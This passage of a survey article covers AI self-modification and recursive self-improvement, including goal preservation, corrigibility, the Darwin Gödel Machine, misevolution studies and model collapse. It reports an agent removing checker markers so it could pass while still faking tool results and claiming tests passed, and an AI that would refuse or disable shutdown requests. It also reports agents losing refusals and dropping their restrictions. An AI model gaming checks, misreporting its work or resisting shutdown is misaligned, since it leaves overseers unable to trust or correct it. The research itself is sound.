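The limit on errors in the utility function is also hard to meet, because it applies to every possible situation. A chess agent might score all normal games correctly but give the maximum score to a worthless position that only a bug can produce. Then ε is 1 and the bound on the loss is 20, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 10 anyway.

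The exponential decline is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will suffer it. Their comparison also overstates the role of self-modification, because they assume that an agent that can't rewrite itself stays within ε of the best choice at every step. A fixed program could count its steps and start misbehaving at step 67, with the same result. The decline happens because nothing requires the agent's later choices to be as good as its first one. If every successor also had to choose within ε of the best option at the time, the loss would stay within ε.

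### What a forecast of the goal depends on

These models give the agent an explicit utility function, which today's neural networks may not have. What a network writes about its values is not a reliable substitute for one. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) found that language models kept the main words for their values through many rewrites, but warned that this doesn't guarantee they kept acting on those values.

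The agent must also know what each rewrite will do. Everitt and colleagues assume that it does, and acknowledge that a more realistic model would have it learn this. If the effects are uncertain, even a perfectly rational agent may gamble with its goal. Suppose that the chess agent can install an upgrade with a 60 per cent chance of making its play perfect from the next step, and a 40 per cent chance of setting its utility function to "always 1". By its present goal, success is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6, and failure is worth 1.5. The upgrade's expected value is

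0.6 × 9.6 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 6.36.

That is more than the 6 it expects without the upgrade, so the realistic agent accepts a 40 per cent chance of losing its goal.

The models also assume that the goal changes only when the agent chooses to change it, which leaves out copying errors and people who edit the goal from outside. They treat self-modification as a separate part of each action, but a real machine is part of its surroundings, so its ordinary actions can modify it too. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer, which changes its policy without any decision to do so.

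An agent can also lose the ability to learn while keeping its utility function. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies agents that modify themselves only after proving that the change will immediately increase their utility. Such an agent might keep enlarging its model of the world because each larger model fits past data better. But a model flexible enough to fit any data can memorise its examples without learning anything about new cases. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this to human correction. If an agent can adopt models of unlimited flexibility, it may no longer be able to learn from a finite number of corrections how to behave in other situations.

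The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the theorems on goal preservation as conditional results about idealised agents. It treats the effect of long sequences of updates on systems built from language models as an open question.

### Agents that accept a new goal

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to remove an agent's incentive to resist correction. In this model, the agent's goal is part of the state of the world, so both the agent and people can change it. A goal is corrigible if it gives the agent no reason to avoid changes that people request through an approved channel.

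In Hudson's example, an AI must cross a tile to reach its target. Crossing the tile may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. Suppose that going straight to the target and refusing any request is worth 10, pressing the button first is worth 9 because of the detour, and going straight there and accepting requests is worth 5. The AI will refuse requests. If its designers forbid refusal, it will press the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it may cross the tile repeatedly to trigger more of them.

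Hudson's solution has three parts:

1. Let the agent refuse any change at no cost. It then has no reason to take a costly route to preventing one, such as pressing the button.
2. Give the agent its reward as soon as it chooses an action, and make it care only about that reward. The reward is what it predicts the action would earn under the original goal *if it refused changes*, whether or not it actually refuses them.
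3. Add a small bonus for accepting changes.

With a bonus of 0.1, going straight to the target is worth 10 if the AI refuses requests and 10.1 if it accepts them. Pressing the button first is worth 9 or 9.1. The AI therefore goes straight to the target and accepts any request to shut down.

Hudson proves that this works without reducing performance for any agent that doesn't directly value having a particular goal. Other ways of preventing a change must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, since otherwise it has no reason to avoid them.

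If the construction succeeds, the specification alone no longer determines the agent's long-run goal. A forecaster would also have to predict what the people with access to the approved channel will ask for.

### Disagreement about where self-improvement leads

Even a reliable forecast of an agent's goal would leave much of its future uncertain. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one.

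In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to start such a process. Suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the list was so varied because people were imagining three very different outcomes:

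- AI much like today's but far more capable, which still acts mainly through computers.
- AI that acts in the physical world by itself, perhaps by running factories that build robots, but reasons in terms that people can understand.
- AI that thinks in concepts people can't grasp. Conitzer compares asking for human feedback in this case to asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey.

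Conitzer doesn't know how anyone would show that one of these three descriptions is more likely than another. The theorems about goal preservation don't help much, because an agent whose goal is still to win at chess could fit any of them.

Some researchers hope to have AI keep its successors safe. Conitzer objects that if people automated this work completely, their last contribution would be building the AI that does it, and they would have to get that right without a clear idea of what could go wrong.

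Conitzer also uses a two-party game to show how much depends on the size of the risk. Each party decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1, but its process does expected damage r to both parties.

| Expected damage r | Each party's best choice | Result for each party |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Start | 1/2, better than if neither starts |
| 3/4 | Start | −1/2, worse than if neither starts |
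| 3/2 | Don't start | 0 |

The table is based on the assumption that two processes do twice the damage of one. If they instead do no more damage than one, each party does best at r = 3/2 by doing what it expects the other to do. Neither party can therefore use the game to decide what to do without estimating r and how the risks combine, and Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to make those estimates.

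## Experiments with systems that rewrite or train their successors

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have run programs that rewrite their own rules, and the results have often surprised them. One of the first was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It looked for useful ideas in fields from mathematics to war games by applying rules of thumb, each rated by how much it had contributed. Lenat stored the rules in the same format as the ideas, so Eurisko could also use its rules to edit the rules themselves.

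In 1983 Lenat described a new rule in Eurisko that had quickly reached almost the highest possible rating. Whenever the program made a valuable discovery, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might write, so he finally made a small part of the program inaccessible to them.

The ecologist Thomas Ray started Tierra around 1990 with a single program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. The copies filled a block of memory, random errors altered some of them, and a separate routine deleted mostly the oldest to make room. Soon there were parasites, programs of about 45 instructions that had lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Then came programs that resisted the parasites, and later others that took over the parasites' processor time. Ray hadn't written any of these programs,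 but because the errors were pseudorandom, the specification determined when each parasite would appear.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the Python code that tells the model how to work. It then repeats four steps:

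1. Pick a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent study the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and propose a new feature for its code.
3. Have the parent write the feature into its code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

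An agent can rewrite its tools, its instructions to the model and the order in which it works, but not the model itself, the tests, the archive or how the system picks parents.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the top score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which had played no part in its selection, so the improvement wasn't just luck in selecting the best scorer.

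Two controls did worse. In one, the first agent wrote all the changes, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only the latest working version, and one bad rewrite made later improvements harder. A rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected two of the best agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, because they scored worse than their parents.

The 80 iterations produced fewer than 80 generations because each iteration added one agent to a branching tree. On SWE-bench, two iterations ran at a time, so the longest possible line of descent was about 40 rewrites.

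In another experiment, an agent gamed its score. The language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and invented the result, such as reporting that tests had passed when it hadn't run any. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 150 iterations with a score that rewarded fixing this. The agent's code put special markers around real tool calls, and a hidden checker searched for those markers in the model's text, where they would appear only if the model was imitating a call. One agent got a perfect score after two rewrites by removing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The checker then found no imitations, although the agent hadn't fixed the problem of invented tool calls.

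In the earlier example of drift under a time-limited gate, the decline had to stop because a program couldn't pass a test without doing the task. Here an agent could pass without doing the task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw this more often when agents could read the checker, so hiding it helped.

### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a fixed, handwritten procedure for turning test logs into proposals. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system rewrite this procedure too. They tested it on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They ran each method five times, with 100 iterations per run. The table gives the median score on new tasks, with a 95 per cent interval in brackets.

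| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| The same, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

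The first agent's scores of zero make the gains look larger than they are, because it failed at paper review by giving its answers in the wrong format. The advantage over the hand-adapted version could also be due to chance.

The intervals are more informative for forecasting such a system. With only five runs, they effectively range from the worst run to the best. Without an archive, the typical run scored 0 on paper review and at least one scored 0.560. All five began with the same program, but their results differed because the language model's answers vary at random.

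Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also moved the evolved agents to a new field, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 iterations, the evolved agents produced much better graders, while the first agent typically produced no improvement. Nearly all the benefit came from the part of an agent that writes improvements. This shows that a system can get better at improving itself, but the researchers say their results don't establish that improvement will accelerate or continue without limit.

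Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, addresses a weakness in how the original picks parents. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent with a good score may have poor descendants, so this version picks parents by how productive their whole line of descent is.

All these systems have some part that stays fixed. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives two more examples. Dream-RSI revises its exploration strategy but not its underlying coding agent, and Metaⁿ applies one fixed operation to each successive layer of generated programs.

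### Does safety survive self-improvement?

Higher scores don't show whether an agent still refuses harmful requests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured refusal rates before and after several kinds of self-improvement. One coding agent built on a large Qwen model spent three rounds summarising lessons from ordinary programming tasks. With those lessons in its instructions, it refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent. In another test, a system spent 20 iterations improving the sequence of steps it used to write code, and its refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The final sequence looked harmless because it just made three attempts and chose the best, but the attempt it chose was often the most detailed and therefore the most harmful.

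Two systems followed over time deteriorated in very different ways. Models that trained on tasks they had invented became less safe gradually over 200 steps, a decline that a forecaster could have roughly extrapolated. A customer-service agent with a growing memory seemed stable until it suddenly collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it learned to associate refunds with good ratings. Five earlier checks, one every ten rounds, showed no sign of the coming collapse.

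In a related test with handwritten memories, the models never acted against the interests of users or businesses when the memories were absent, so the memories caused that behaviour. The coding result is harder to interpret because the experiment compared an agent given a page of lessons with one given no added text, and any long text about getting programs to work might have made the model less cautious. *SEABench* (2026) argues more broadly that such comparisons can't separate failures due to self-improvement from those due to chance or other causes.

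*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed an agent through more than 800 steps of harmless web tasks. The success rate of attacks on it rose from about 52 per cent to over 55 per cent and never returned to its starting level. The paper concludes that the change wasn't random, but a quantity that drifts at random can also stay above its starting point for a long time. Repeating the run several times, or comparing the agent with one that had no growing memory, would have been a better test.

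Undoing a visible change may not restore the old behaviour. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent a description of itself as careful, then replaced it with one that called for quick decisions and let it build up memories. A second model rated how strongly the agent showed the new style:

| Condition | Rating |
|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 |
| New description, no memories | 7.0 |
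| New description with memories | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 |

About two-thirds of the shift remained, since (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. A forecast based on the agent's restored description would have been wrong. But the memories came from users who asked for speed and confidence, and Tallam didn't test an agent that kept its original description while working with the same users. The users may have caused most of the lasting change.

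*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) claims that safety must decay in any isolated society of agents, because disorder always increases in an isolated system. The paper includes logs of agents gradually giving up their restrictions, but the general argument is wrong. A program that starts at 2 and adds 2 at every rewrite is also isolated, and its number is always even.

### Do starting values matter?

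In the best-controlled of these studies, *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen gave a coding agent a short statement of values and let it improve a program for 15 iterations, with 10 runs for each statement. Some agents were told to value openness to change, and others to value conservation. For comparison, other agents received either no statement or irrelevant text of about the same length. Across six tasks, the irrelevant text made no detectable overall difference.

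On a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, every run with the openness statement beat every run with the conservation statement. The openness runs all switched to new search methods, while the conservation runs all kept searching by columns. A few lines of the specification were therefore enough to predict which kind of program an agent would write, though the details varied from run to run.

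However, the prediction depended on the frozen language model. The advantage of openness disappeared with a weaker model, Claude Haiku. The prediction also depended on keeping the values fixed. When the agents could revise their own values, the spread between the groups' scores shrank to about a third, as the openness agents did worse than before and the conservation agents did better. The statements grew to several times their original length, and most became specific to the task.

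Liang and colleagues measured whether the agents' scores converged but did not measure whether their values did. The narrower spread could mean that the agents' starting values were losing influence, but agents with different values can also write equally good programs.

### A chain that forgets where it started

In some chains of successors, the starting point provably stops mattering. In iterated learning, each learner learns from examples produced by the one before. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that under certain conditions such a chain converges to the learners' shared prior, which is what they believe before they see any examples. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes how researchers can use this convergence to find a learner's prior.

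Take two languages, A and B, and learners who start out 70 per cent confident that they will hear A. Speakers of A say "ah" 90 per cent of the time and "oh" otherwise, while speakers of B do the reverse. Each learner hears one word, updates by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities), and picks a language at random with the updated probabilities:

1. A learner who hears "ah" picks A with probability (0.7 × 0.9)/(0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 0.955.
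2. A learner who hears "oh" picks A with probability (0.7 × 0.1)/(0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 0.206.
3. The pupil of an A speaker therefore picks A with probability 0.9 × 0.955 + 0.1 × 0.206, or about 0.880.
4. The pupil of a B speaker picks A with probability 0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9 × 0.206, or about 0.281.

If p is the chance that the present learner speaks A, the chance for the next learner is 0.880p + 0.281(1 − p). This equals p only when p = 0.7, apart from rounding. The distance between p and 0.7 shrinks by about 40 per cent each generation.

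| Generation | Chance of A if the first learner speaks A | Chance of A if the first learner speaks B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.880 | 0.281 |
| 2 | 0.808 | 0.449 |
| 5 | 0.723 | 0.646 |
| 10 | 0.702 | 0.696 |

The probability of each language settles down, but a single chain keeps switching forever, staying with A for about eight generations at a time on average and with B for between three and four. An observer can predict that B will return infinitely often with probability 1, but can't predict which language generation 1,000 will speak.

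The result depends on how learners choose a language and how often speakers make mistakes. If learners always pick the more probable language instead of sampling, those who hear "ah" pick A and those who hear "oh" pick B. A's long-run share is then 50 per cent, even though the prior is the same. If speakers never made mistakes, the first language would last forever. If they made them 1 per cent of the time, the distance between A's share and 0.7 would take about 14 generations to halve, instead of one or two.

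*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a 2007 experiment in which people learned a relation between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Within one to four generations, their answers converged on a rising straight line, whatever relation the chain began with. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) cites a proof that, in a simple model with n possible languages, learners stop learning anything new after a number of rounds that grows only about as fast as log n × log log n.

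### Models trained on their own output

Language and image models can form a similar chain if each new model trains on the previous one's output. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that indiscriminate training on model output makes the rare parts of the original data disappear. Researchers call this model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) attributes it to three sources of error that build up over the generations: a limited sample of data, a model that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training.

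A limited sample can by itself make rare outputs disappear. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's sentences are of a rare kind, and its successor copies the frequencies in a sample of 100 of those sentences. There is a 37 per cent chance that the sample contains none of the rare kind, since 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. If so, neither the successor nor any later model produces one.

Suppose every sentence belongs to one of several kinds, and diversity is the chance that two random sentences are of different kinds. If each model copies a sample of n sentences from its predecessor, diversity falls on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n per generation. With n = 100, only about 0.004 per cent of it is left after 1,000 generations. Eventually only one kind survives, and each kind's chance of surviving equals its initial share. We can therefore predict from the specification that diversity will disappear, but not which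 kind of sentence will remain.

Small changes to the procedure lead to a different long run. If the sample grows with each generation, to 100, 400, 900 and so on, the expected diversity never falls below about 98 per cent of its original level:

(1 − 1/100) × (1 − 1/400) × (1 − 1/900) × … ≈ 0.984.

Keeping the original data also helps. As *Technohybridism* reports, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models can avoid collapse if synthetic data accumulate alongside real data instead of replacing them. In the sentence example, the rare kind stays in the training set because the original examples do. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites error bounds that require a substantial share of real data.

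A developer can also change the training itself. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports that a modified training loss reduced collapse in language models, image models and simple statistical models. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses measurements from one generation to predict the loss of rare kinds of output.

### From eighty rewrites to a million

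The long-run behaviour of the two-language chain is easy to derive because the chain has only two states and the probabilities of switching between them never change. A coding agent's state includes its entire program, and each rewrite can change the probabilities of every later one, so researchers have to run the system and extrapolate.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues report no evidence of harmful behaviour in the agents their system generated. But if each rewrite had a 1 per cent chance of introducing harmful behaviour, a run of 80 rewrites would still introduce none about 45 per cent of the time. The risk may also change during a run, as it did for the customer-service agent.

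The experiments also depend on choices people made outside the system, such as which tests to use and when to stop. A run in which the agent could retrain its language model or rewrite its tests might go quite differently. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left retraining for later because of its cost. Even without retraining, a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

### Building successors at AI companies

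AI companies build successors on a much larger scale, with people still taking part. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

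Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is roughly a doubling of its earlier pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI automating research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes a November filing in which the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR (2026), in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July, but agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

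At double the pace, models are still far from building their successors by themselves. Anthropic's researchers and managers help decide what the next model will be, so even a complete specification of the current model would leave out part of what determines its successor.
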